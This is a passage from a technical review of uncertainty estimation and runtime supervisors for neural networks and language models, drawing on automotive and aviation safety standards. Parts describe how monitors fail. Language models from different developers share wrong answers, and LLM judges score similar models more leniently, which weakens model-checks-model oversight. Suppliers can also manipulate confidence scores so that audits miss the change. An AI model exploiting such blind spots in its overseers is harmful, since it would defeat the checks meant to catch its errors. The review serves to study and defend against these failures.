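The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Across whole question sets, Xiao and colleagues found no useful self-knowledge, and Ashuach and colleagues found almost none. A private signal worth a few hundredths of AUROC on a fifth of the questions would barely change the overall result. When Ashuach and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B as a target, it showed the same pattern, with an advantage on two of the three factual sets. Neither study tested frontier models, whose activations outsiders cannot read. The probes also read only the question, so they would miss any signal that arises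 while the model writes its answer.

### Pinocchio, an external calibrator for closed models

An external estimator for a closed model may have access only to the question and the answer. Hayes and colleagues built Pinocchio for this case. They fine-tuned the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B on 32,419 graded answers from seven models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The questions came from 20 public test sets, most of them chosen because strong models still make many mistakes on them. Pinocchio takes a single pass to estimate the probability that an answer is correct.

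On 1,953 test answers from a matched comparison, the results were:

| Estimate | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic recalibration | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Stated confidence and answer length | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Pinocchio ranks answers far better than stated confidence does. The paper's results table gives Pinocchio 0.863, though a summary in the paper gives 0.88. Stated confidence reached 0.610 alone and 0.65 when combined with answer length, and the summary compares Pinocchio with the combined value. Pinocchio's probabilities are less well calibrated than the recalibrated stated confidence, so an engineer who needs probabilities should recalibrate Pinocchio as well.

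This again compares a trained external estimator with untrained self-reports. Recalibration uses some information from past results to adjust a model's stated confidence, but it can only map the numbers the model has already given to new ones. Hayes and colleagues did not train any of the closed models to judge its own answers, so Pinocchio's lead is not evidence about self-knowledge. The lead does show what a buyer can achieve without access to the model.

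The 0.863 also depends on information that a buyer may lack. Pinocchio's prompt included the names of the test set and the answering model, and without them the AUROC fell to 0.813. The test set's name is a strong hint, because the models answered 88% of the questions correctly in one set and 17% in another. Within single sets, where that hint cannot help, the AUROC averaged 0.793 and ranged from 0.557 to 0.958. A company that uses a model for one kind of task should expect a value in that range.

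Pinocchio's scores depend on the answer as well as the difficulty of the question. On the 397 questions that at least one of the seven models got right and at least one got wrong, Pinocchio ranked right answers above wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of 0.726. A predictor that ignored the answer would get 0.5. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" barely changed its ranking.

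It also transferred to 13 models whose answers it had never seen, with an average AUROC of 0.814. For GPT-6 Astra, which was released after the training, the AUROC was 0.804. This transfer depended on varied training data. When Hayes and colleagues trained on the four strongest models alone, the average AUROC over 11 new models was 0.649, and adding answers from three weaker models raised it to 0.814.

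Calibration transferred less well, with an error of 0.26 on four new open models. Isotonic recalibration with 100 graded answers per model reduced the error to about 0.06. When Hayes and colleagues left five question sets at a time out of the training, the AUROC was almost the same on those sets (0.875) as on the others (0.877).

Even with this estimator, a supervisor would reject most answers on such hard questions. Depending on the model, it could accept 27% to 35% of answers if 90% of those accepted had to be correct, and 14% to 21% if 95% had to be.

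### Agents that take many steps

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a program and reading the results. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent's uncertainty as the joint uncertainty over its whole run. A single answer is the special case of a run with one step. An obvious way to estimate this uncertainty is to multiply the confidence values of the steps, and another is to take the lowest value.

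Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show why multiplying the confidences for each step can give the wrong confidence for the whole task, even if every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an agent's task has two steps and both must succeed. If both steps succeed only when a hidden coin lands heads, the right confidence for each step is 50% and the product is 25%, but the agent completes the task half the time. If the first step instead succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails of the same toss, the confidences and their product are unchanged, but the agent never completes the task.

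The successive video frames of a traffic sign posed the same problem, because their errors were not independent. With agents, success in one step can also make failure in another more likely. Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success would also be wrong because agents can recover from errors. For example, an agent that repeats a failed search may still finish the task.

Lin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the agent's confidence with the final outcome separately at several points in the run, because underconfidence at early steps can cancel overconfidence at late ones in an overall average. In their experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of the current step.

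Some of the uncertainty also lies outside the model. A search tool may return an outdated page, and examining the model's weights or probabilities cannot reveal that. In Sánchez's document test, adding irrelevant files to the folder lowered the accuracy of all six models by 4 to 18 percentage points. The models may have reasoned correctly from the files they opened but missed the relevant one.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) calibrates an agent's confidence from the pattern of signals across all the steps of a run. An estimator built for single answers does not automatically work on individual steps. When Hayes and colleagues used Pinocchio to judge each step of a model's reasoning, the AUROC was 0.53.

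## When the component and its estimator fail together

A wrong output does harm only if the supervisor accepts it. How often that happens depends on how often the component errs and what share of its errors the estimator misses. The same fog, dirt or labelling mistake can raise both, and then an estimator that did well in tests may give little protection.

### The rate of undetected errors

Let e be the component's error rate and m the *miss rate*, the share of its errors that the estimator fails to flag. The rate of undetected errors, which is the residual hazard, is

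h = e · m

If the component has an error rate of 1% and the estimator misses 10% of those errors, the rate of undetected errors, h, is 0.1%. If fog raises the miss rate to 60%, h rises to 0.6%, even if the component is no worse in fog than in clear weather. Usually it is worse, and if its error rate in fog is 10%, h is 6%.

Suppose that 5% of images show fog and have the error and miss rates just given, while the other 95% have an error rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. The overall rate of undetected errors is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 6%, or about 0.4%, and three quarters of it comes from the foggy images. Engineers who knew the overall error rate (1.45%) but had measured the miss rate only in clear weather would calculate 1.45% × 10% = 0.145%, which is too low by a factor of 2.7.

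A larger test of the same kind corrects this slowly, because only errors provide information about the miss rate. A test with 10,000 images and a 1% error rate contains 100 errors, perhaps three of them in fog. If the estimator catches all three, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its miss rate in fog is still 63% at 95% confidence.

Shared causes also limit how much a better estimator can help. Let β be the share of the component's errors whose cause also blinds the estimator. If the estimator misses all of these and a share m of the rest, then

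h = e · (β + (1 − β) · m)

With e = 1%, β = 10% and m = 10%, h is 0.19%. Cutting m to 1% lowers h only to 0.109%, and no further improvement on ordinary errors can bring h below e · β, which is 0.1%. Reliability engineers use a similar calculation, the *beta-factor model*, for duplicated hardware.

### Causes that the two can share

An external estimator can avoid more of these causes than an in-component estimate can, but only if engineers design it that way:

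| Shared cause | Example | In-component estimate | External estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Steam on the lens makes a 30 look like an 80 | Always shares it | Can use another sensor, such as GPS or radar |
| Training data | No training image showed a snow-covered sign | Shares it, unless ensemble members train on different data | Can learn from data collected separately |
| Architecture or pretrained features | Early layers discard the detail that separates two signs | Shares it, unless ensemble members differ in design | Can be a different kind of model, but a probe shares it |
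| Mistaken labels | Annotators entered one design of "30" sign as "50" | Shares them, unless ensemble members use separate labels | Can use labels or facts from another source |

The usual ensemble method trains every member on the same images and labels, so the exceptions in the third column are rare. The external estimators described earlier are also less independent of the component than the word "external" suggests. ConfidNet and the Dirichlet meta-model learn from the component's training images and activations, and a box monitor takes its ranges from both. An uncertainty wrapper uses new images for its bounds, but those may also lack snow if the same test cars collected them on the same roads in the same summer.

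An estimator that shares a sensor with the component can sometimes catch the component's errors, because some faults are visible in the image. Sun glare ruins a segmentation network's output, but the observer network trained on glare could recognise many of the resulting errors from the same camera image. If a vandal has neatly changed a 30 speed limit sign to an 80, however, the image looks like one of a genuine 80 sign. No estimator that depends on the camera can be expected to catch that, but a map of legal speed limits could.

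Mistaken labels are the hardest of these causes to detect. If annotators label one design of "30" sign as "50", the component learns to output "50" for it. Engineers then compare the output with the label, record a correct answer, and train the error predictor to accept it. The final test uses labels from the same annotators, so it also counts these outputs as correct. The measured rate of undetected errors for such signs is therefore zero, and adding more images labeled the same way would not change it.

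### Calibration under distribution shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of what happens to uncertainty estimates when the data change. They trained networks on clean photographs and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test images, made with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. The table gives the ECE at the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile of the corrupted versions:

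| Method | Photographs, ten categories | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057, 0.127, 0.288 | 0.057, 0.102, 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022, 0.049, 0.180 | 0.031, 0.072, 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021, 0.034, 0.174 | 0.017, 0.043, 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031, 0.037, 0.110 | 0.022, 0.032, 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the corruption grew stronger. Temperature scaling is the clearest example of why a good test result may not last. On the ten-category photographs, it had a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile but a much higher one at the upper quartile. Engineers fit the temperature once, on clean images, so it stays the same when noise changes the logits. On an ad-click data set, where Ovadia and colleagues created shift by randomly replacing some input values, temperature scaling gave a higher median ECE than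 no correction (0.113 against 0.097).

Ensembles performed best on most of the tasks. A single network with twice as many filters did not match them, so their advantage does not come from size alone. Five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. But even the best method could be badly overconfident. In a test with DNA sequences from 10 familiar and 60 unfamiliar groups of bacteria, fewer than 65% of the outputs with a confidence of at least 90% were correct.

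ECE can rise without a rise in the miss rate. On Weiss and Tonella's corrupted digits, the softmax supervisor missed only about 8% of the errors, but it rejected half of the images.

The miss rate also rose in more recent tests. In the 2026 runway experiment, strong noise raised the detector's error rate from 20% to 82% and the box monitor's miss rate from 80% to 94%. Results on Humanity's Last Exam show that harder questions can also worsen language models' calibration.

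### Language models that make the same mistakes

If the component is a language model, a different company's model seems like a natural external check. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong.

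On the first leaderboard, the pairs agreed on 60% of these questions on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have agreed a third of the time. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

A supervisor might accept an answer whenever a second model gives the same one. Suppose the second model is also wrong on half of the component's errors. If the two wrong answers match 60% of the time, the supervisor misses 30% of the component's errors. If the second model picked its wrong answers at random, the supervisor would miss 17%.

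Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agree most. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer added 7 percentage points to agreement and a shared base architecture added 8. On the first, a shared developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. According to the fitted equation, two models from different developers that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time.

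Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Using one to check the other would have given almost no protection on these questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right:

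κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models agree, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option. c_exp is how often they would agree if they had the same accuracies but erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With four options and two models that are each right 80% of the time, c_exp is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.653. If they agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.28. κ would be 0 for independent models and 1 for identical, fully confident models.

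They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. κ was higher in the more accurate groups. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. An unusual architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

In another experiment, nine models judged without an answer key whether other models' free-text answers were right, and they tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all the judges, the relation between similarity and score remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with partial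 correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. They point out that this correlation does not establish that similarity causes the higher scores.

Some of the measured agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they chose at random. Mistakes in the answer key add to this. If 3% of the keys are wrong and two models both give the true answer to those questions, the test counts them as shared errors. For two models that each score 90%, those questions would make up at least 30% of the ones both "get wrong", and for weaker models the share would be smaller. Bad labels could therefore partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy. Kim and colleagues' smaller test, where 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, has the same weakness, because one odd human rating makes all the models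 appear to err in the same direction.

These results are compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding that a stronger model is the better judge. A stronger judge is wrong less often, and that can outweigh its higher agreement with the component when both are wrong. For example, if a judge errs on half of the component's errors and agrees with the component on 60% of those, it misses 30% of the component's errors. A stronger judge that errs on 30% and agrees on 74% of those would miss 22%, or 18% if agreement stayed at 60%. Both studies used models that are at least a year old, so the rates may differ for current ones.

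### Misstated uncertainty

The failures described so far were accidental, but a company that controls a component can also change its confidence scores on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any ordinary feed-forward network there is another that gives different confidence scores in one chosen region of the inputs and identical outputs everywhere else. In the paper's example, a lender's system reports low confidence for a group of applicants the lender would rather not serve, so they go to a slow manual review and the lender never has to reject them openly. In the paper's experiments, confidence in the chosen region dropped but accuracy stayed nearly the same, so an audit of accuracy alone would miss the change.

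A supplier of a safety component would be tempted to do the opposite and report high confidence so that the supervisor rejects less. In both cases, the remedy is to compare the scores with outcomes on data that the supplier did not choose.

Confidential Guardian does this without revealing the network. The auditor provides labelled reference data. The company commits to one fixed network, runs it on the data, and produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which cryptographically proves a statement without disclosing the information behind it. The proof shows that the scores came from that network and that the network's calibration error is below a public limit in every bin.

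The proof takes longer for larger networks. For small networks that process tables, it takes less than a second per case. For an image network with 50 layers, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 GB of communication per image, so 1,000 images would take almost four days on the laptop they used. The audit works only where the reference data cover the affected region, and detection got worse as the researchers removed cases from that region. A failed audit does not prove bad intent, because networks trained honestly are often miscalibrated too.

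In a test with photographs, the reported ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.182, although the manipulation targeted only willow trees, which were 1% of the data. This rise is hard to explain, because changing the scores of 1% of the images can move the ECE by at most about 0.02. Either the manipulation also affected other images or the reference data contained far more willows. In both cases, a well-targeted change would be harder to detect from the overall ECE than this rise suggests. The check on each bin is less prone to this weakness, since the error in the affected bin was 0.58.

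If a buyer trains an external estimator on its own records of the component's errors, it doesn't need to trust the supplier's scores, but it does have to trust whoever runs the estimator.

### Independence in the road-vehicle standards

Car makers faced the problem of shared causes long before they used neural networks. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls failures *dependent* if the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities. Dependent failures are of two kinds. In a *common-cause failure*, one event disables both parts, as when a camera and its backup share a power supply that fails. In a *cascading failure*, one part's failure causes the other to fail, as when a faulty program overwrites another program's memory. Two parts are independent if neither kind of failure can lead to a violation of a safety goal.

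The standard grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. If two parts are sufficiently independent, engineers may divide a D requirement between them so that each has to meet only B. To justify this, they carry out a *dependent-failure analysis*. They list what the two parts have in common, such as inputs, power, memory, surroundings, identical components and development work. If a shared item could plausibly make both parts fail, they remove it, add a safeguard, or explain why it cannot violate the safety goal.

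A component with a softmax supervisor would do badly in such an analysis, because the score comes from the same image, weights and labels as the answer. A probe has a separate final stage, but faults in the network's activations reach it directly, which is a cascading failure. An uncertainty wrapper with a rain sensor and GPS does better, although its decision tree still depends on the labels. Multiplying the error rates of two networks, like multiplying the uncertainties of successive frames, assumes independence, which the analysis is supposed to establish. Two networks that are each wrong on 1% of images would both be wrong on 0.01% if their errors were independent. If one is also wrong on a fifth of the images the other gets wrong, both are wrong on 0.2%, twenty times as many.

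ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a network can misread a sign when every part of the car is working. ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses AI specifically. It applies to AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds and covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs or systematic errors. ISO published it in December 2024 as a *publicly available specification*, which reflects less consensus than a full international standard. The first edition was still current in mid-2026.

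The specification describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO says the specification focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep networks, in detail. At the draft stage, ISO's list of topics included architectural measures for controlling failures, which would include a supervisor with a fallback. A framework this general leaves the manufacturer to justify its choice of estimator, including how often the estimator misses errors under conditions that also affect the component.

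### What EASA expects of aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more specific guidance in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, from March 2024. The guidance starts from how aviation treats conventional software. Safety assessors assign failure probabilities to hardware but not to software. For software, they rely on strict development methods and use *common mode analysis* to look for errors that could affect several parts at once. Since a neural network errs at some rate even when its developers have made no mistake, EASA also wants performance figures from which assessors can estimate the probability of each relevant kind of failure.

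According to the paper, applicants should derive independence requirements and plan for inputs outside the conditions the network was designed for. They should use some combination of monitoring that detects such inputs and functions that keep the system working or at least safe. The paper notes that monitoring the limits of those conditions is fairly simple for a few sensor values and can be much harder for images, which matches the experience with the runway monitors.

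EASA uses permissive wording for uncertainty estimates, saying that machine-learning applications "may be able to estimate uncertainties associated with their outputs" and that these estimates may feed monitoring functions that contribute to the safety case. It does require applicants to list the sources of uncertainty and classify each as epistemic or aleatoric. EASA handles epistemic uncertainty mainly through its rules for training and data. It counts sensor noise and wrong labels, two of the four shared causes in the table above, as aleatoric and expects applicants to assess and mitigate them separately.

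For now, EASA also will not accept machine-learning items at the two highest levels of development assurance for aircraft systems, A and B, which apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. In conventional aircraft design, as in ISO 26262, independent parts can each receive a lower level than the function they share. EASA rules out lowering the level of any item inside a machine-learning constituent, which seems to mean that applicants cannot assign lower levels to two networks inside one constituent on the grounds that the networks check each other.

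None of this is binding yet. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and highly automated operations in which the person responsible may be remote or absent, so a human decision would not always be available as a fallback. EASA still called it a proposed issue in a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities.

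The formal rules are at a similar stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include robustness against errors and faults, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve it. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. At the end of May 2026, the second proposal was not among the newest entries in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*.

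EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists only the first proposal among the agency's recent work. It suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, including how they will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment. It also applies the independence principle to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but if people rely on its outputs without such a check, it should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

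## From an estimate to a decision

Whether the system should use an output depends on the probability that the output is wrong, how much harm a wrong output would do, and how much the system would lose by switching to its fallback.

### Weighing an error against the fallback

Let q be the probability that an output is wrong, C_e the cost of acting on a wrong output, and C_f the cost of using the fallback. Accepting the output costs q · C_e on average, and rejecting it costs C_f either way. The supervisor should therefore accept if

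q · C_e < C_f, or equivalently q < C_f / C_e

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best possible rejection rule, which has this form. If acting on a misread sign has a loss of 1,000 and driving at a cautious default speed has a loss of 5, the threshold is 0.5%. On a quiet road where an error has a loss of only 100, the threshold is 5%.

Chow also pointed out that the error rate follows from the rejection rates. If the probabilities are right, the expected residual hazard over n outputs is

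h = (1/n) Σ_accepted q_i

For example, 850 accepted readings with an average q of 2.35% contain an estimated 20 errors. This calculation requires no labels, but if the estimates are too low, h is too low as well.

Wrong estimates can also lead to wrong decisions. Suppose the estimate for an image is 0.4% and the true probability is 2%. With a threshold of 0.5%, the supervisor accepts at an expected cost of 20 when the fallback would have cost 5, a loss of 15. If the estimate is 2% and the true probability is 0.4%, it uses the fallback at a cost of 5 when accepting had an expected cost of 4, a loss of only 1. If an error costs 100 instead of 1000, the threshold is 5%, and the supervisor accepts with either estimate. An inaccurate estimate therefore matters only if it and the true probability q are on opposite sides of the threshold, and the expected loss is then |q · C_e − C_f|. An average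 measure such as ECE can't show whether estimates are accurate near the threshold.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections if the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each category. If a network were overconfident only about "50" signs, engineers could make the threshold for those signs stricter without changing the others.

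The rule also has to allow for different kinds of error. In its general form, it compares C_f with the expected cost of the output,

r(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · cost(y, output)

where y runs over the possible true answers. Suppose the network reads two signs as "50" with a correct probability of 95% each. Acting on "50" costs 1,000 if the limit is really 30, and 10 if it is really 80.

| | Chance of 30 | Chance of 80 | Expected cost | Decision if the fallback costs 5 |
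|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | 0.3% | 4.7% | 3.5 | Accept |
| Second sign | 4.7% | 0.3% | 47 | Reject |

A supervisor that used only the highest score would treat the two signs alike.

The penalty for using the fallback can vary too. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as a function c(x) of the input, which gives every input its own threshold. For example, slowing down delays a car by a few seconds on an empty road but may cause a collision on a motorway.

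### Thresholds without costs

Engineers often can't put the two costs on one scale, for instance when errors cause injuries and rejections cause delays. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's approach with two that avoid the problem. One fixes the highest tolerable error rate among accepted outputs and accepts as many as possible, as in the selective risk control described earlier. The other fixes the acceptance rate and minimises the errors. They prove that the best strategy has the same form in all three cases, which is to accept an output if its expected cost r(x) is below a threshold. (Outputs exactly at the threshold may need a random choice.)

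Since only the threshold differs, the two alternatives need discrimination but not calibration. Their decisions can still differ from those of the cost rule. Suppose half the outputs have an error probability of 0.1% and the other half 0.9%. A target error rate of 0.5% lets all of them through, because their average is 0.5%, but the cost rule with a threshold of 0.5% rejects the second half. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), limiting the rejection rate suits systems limited by how fast somebody can process the rejected cases.

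Weiss and Tonella chose their thresholds in yet another way, by tolerating a fixed rate of false alarms on validation data. This requires no costs and keeps availability predictable as long as conditions stay the same. But the false-alarm rate depends only on the correct outputs, so it gives no information about whether the errors that get through are affordable. Applying the example costs to their plain traffic-sign network gives these averages per image:

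| Supervisor | An error costs 1,000 | An error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 210 | 21 |
| Set to reject 1% of correct outputs | about 111 | about 12 |
| Set to reject 10% of correct outputs | about 31 | about 4.3 |
| Always uses the fallback | 5 | 5 |

If the penalty for an error is 1,000, the car would do better to ignore the network than to use it with either supervisor. A much stricter threshold might still pick out a group of readings with an error rate below 0.5%, which the car could use. If the penalty is 100, using the network with the stricter supervisor is slightly better than ignoring it.

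### Switching to a simpler controller

The *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified by conventional means. The complex controller normally drives, but a switch transfers control to the simple one before the vehicle reaches a state where the simple controller could no longer keep it safe. The safety argument then depends on the switch and the simple controller, not the complex one.

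Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s. Its simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. The car covers 10 m during the delay and 40 m while braking, so the switch must act while an obstacle is still more than 50 m away. If the switch needs another second to detect the problem, this distance grows to 70 m.

This arrangement assumes that the switch has reliable information about the obstacle. If the distance to the obstacle comes from the same neural network that misleads the complex controller, the switch needs a separate sensor, such as radar, or an estimate of the network's uncertainty. Groß and colleagues describe a related design by Henne and colleagues that collects uncertainty estimates from several stages of perception and merges the network's results with those of a verified but less capable safety path.

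Some systems, like the drone that must find an emergency landing spot, have no harmless fallback. For time-critical tasks such as collision detection, Ruggieri and Pugnana suggest using the uncertainty estimate to inform the decision-maker or to trigger fixed rules.

### Four designs for an uncertain value

Replacing a doubtful value with a worst-case default discards all the information in it. Groß and colleagues compare this design, their uncertainty supervisor, with three alternatives, using trucks that follow each other closely in a platoon. The gap between two trucks must cover the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance, which is

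v² / (2 · g · μ)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the friction between the leader's tyres and the road. At 20 m/s, the leader needs 18.5 m to stop if μ is 1.1, the highest value assumed possible, and 25.5 m if μ is 0.8. If the follower could rely on 0.8, it could drive 7 m closer. The dangerous mistake is an estimate of μ that is too low, because the leader could then stop sooner than expected.

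The *uncertainty supervisor* checks a single value for μ, which in the simulation was the network's prediction plus a fixed margin. Suppose the prediction is 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the margin is 0.15, which gives a value of 0.95. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true friction exceeds 0.95 is about 9 in 100,000. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, the supervisor rejects 0.95 and uses 1.1 instead.

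A *safety margin selector* receives the whole distribution and picks the lowest value that meets the limit. Here that value is 0.97, which is 4.26 standard deviations above the prediction, so the trucks keep part of the benefit. Both designs also have an *adaptive* version, in which the tolerated uncertainty depends on the driving situation. As under the cost rule, the limit can be looser at low speed because a collision does less harm.

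The simulation drew speeds between 60 and 80 km/h and a realistic mix of weather. It assumed that a driver supervised the truck half the time, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 under supervision and 1 in a million otherwise. The average gaps were:

| Design | 0.1 s reaction time | 0.8 s reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worst case | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| One uncertainty value for all situations | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
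| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

The best design saves 4.3 m in both cases, which is 29% of the shorter gap and 13% of the longer one. Using the whole distribution saves about 2 m, while adapting the limit to the situation saves only about 0.3 m, although Groß and colleagues emphasise the benefit of adapting. Adapting the limit saves little because, on a bell curve, relaxing it tenfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, moves the cut-off only from 4.75 to 4.26 standard deviations.

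In the simulation, the uncertainty estimates came from the same distributions as the friction values, so they were exactly right. Such limits would be hard to justify for a real estimator. Checking them by counting errors would take millions of error-free samples, so these designs rely on the bell curve being accurate far out in its tail. They also need a precise network, since none of them improved on the worst case when the predicted friction was 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

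Adaptive limits can also be abused. ISO 26262 warns against listing driving situations in so much detail that the required safety level drops inappropriately. A manufacturer could otherwise divide a dangerous manoeuvre into many rare situations and assign a loose limit to each.

### Checking a runway's corners against its known shape

The supervisors so far compare an uncertainty estimate with a limit. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, combine an in-component estimate with an external test of whether the output is physically possible. Their system works out an aircraft's position from a camera image of the runway:

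1. A network locates the runway's four corners in the image and gives a variance for each coordinate, which it learns with the Gaussian loss described earlier.
2. A program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these points to the known runway, giving less weight to uncertain points.
3. The program calculates where the corners should appear from that position and compares this with the network's output.
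4. It divides each difference by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for the fitting in step 2. The sum s is large if no position fits all four corners.

The test comes from satellite navigation, where it is called *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring*. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether the measured distances are consistent with one position. Here, four corners with two coordinates each give eight measurements. The aircraft's position and orientation have three unknowns each, so two *degrees of freedom* are left for the check.

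If the network's errors follow its predicted bell curves, s has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and

P(s > c) = exp(−c/2)

If engineers tolerate a false alarm on one image in 1,000, they set the threshold c to 2 ln 1,000, or about 13.8. This threshold again comes from a tolerated false-alarm rate, not from costs.

The paper's printed algorithm has its accept and reject branches reversed. It rejects the output if the chi-squared density at s, which is ½ exp(−s/2), is above a threshold. The density is highest for a perfect fit, so the algorithm would reject good fits and accept bad ones. The paper's text gives the correct rule, which is to raise an alarm when s is too large. Swapping the branches solves the problem for four corners, but with five or more points the density is also low near s = 0, so the swapped version would reject nearly perfect fits too. Comparing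 s itself with a threshold avoids this.

Valentin and colleagues trained their networks on runway images and tested them on 1,261 others. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network, and the system processed 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop. On ordinary images, s closely followed the theoretical distribution.

The standard deviations were slightly too small, and the paper suggests increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. Standard deviations understated by that much would make s 44% too high, which raises the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 120. Larger standard deviations make s smaller, so more faults get through. Valentin and colleagues therefore also have the effect backwards when they say that slightly overstated uncertainty is safer because it keeps the check sensitive.

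To test the check, they recreated a mistake the network had made on one image, where it placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. When they applied the same shift to all the test images, the values of s were clearly separate from the normal ones. They report no detection rate and tested no smaller shifts, which would be harder to detect. The images had also already been cropped so that each contained the whole runway, so the test doesn't cover mistakes by the detector that would crop images in flight.

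The variances and the check detect different problems. In the 184 m example, the network can give every corner a small variance, and only the known shape of the runway reveals the mistake. In haze, the network may give all four corners large variances. The differences are then small relative to the variances and the check passes, so only the variances show that the position estimate is too rough for landing.

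The check is not fully independent, because it uses the network's variances to judge whether a difference is large. It also cannot detect errors that together fit some other position of the aircraft. For example, if the network shifts all four corners slightly to the left, the result looks almost the same as if the aircraft had turned a little to the right. With independent errors of typical size, only a quarter of the total squared error shows up in s on average (two degrees of freedom out of eight). Adding four more known points on the runway would raise this to ten out of sixteen.

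### Letting a person decide

If the fallback is a person, C_f includes the person's own mistakes. *Learning to defer* means training a system to choose between the network and a human expert for each case. Suppose an error costs 1,000 and the expert's time costs 5:

| | Network wrong | Expert wrong | Cost of using the network | Cost of asking the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10% | 15% | 100 | 155 |
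| Case B | 3% | 0.5% | 30 | 10 |

A supervisor that could refer only one case to the expert and used only the network's uncertainty would choose A, even though the expert is more useful on B. A good deferral rule therefore needs records of the expert's decisions as well as the network's.

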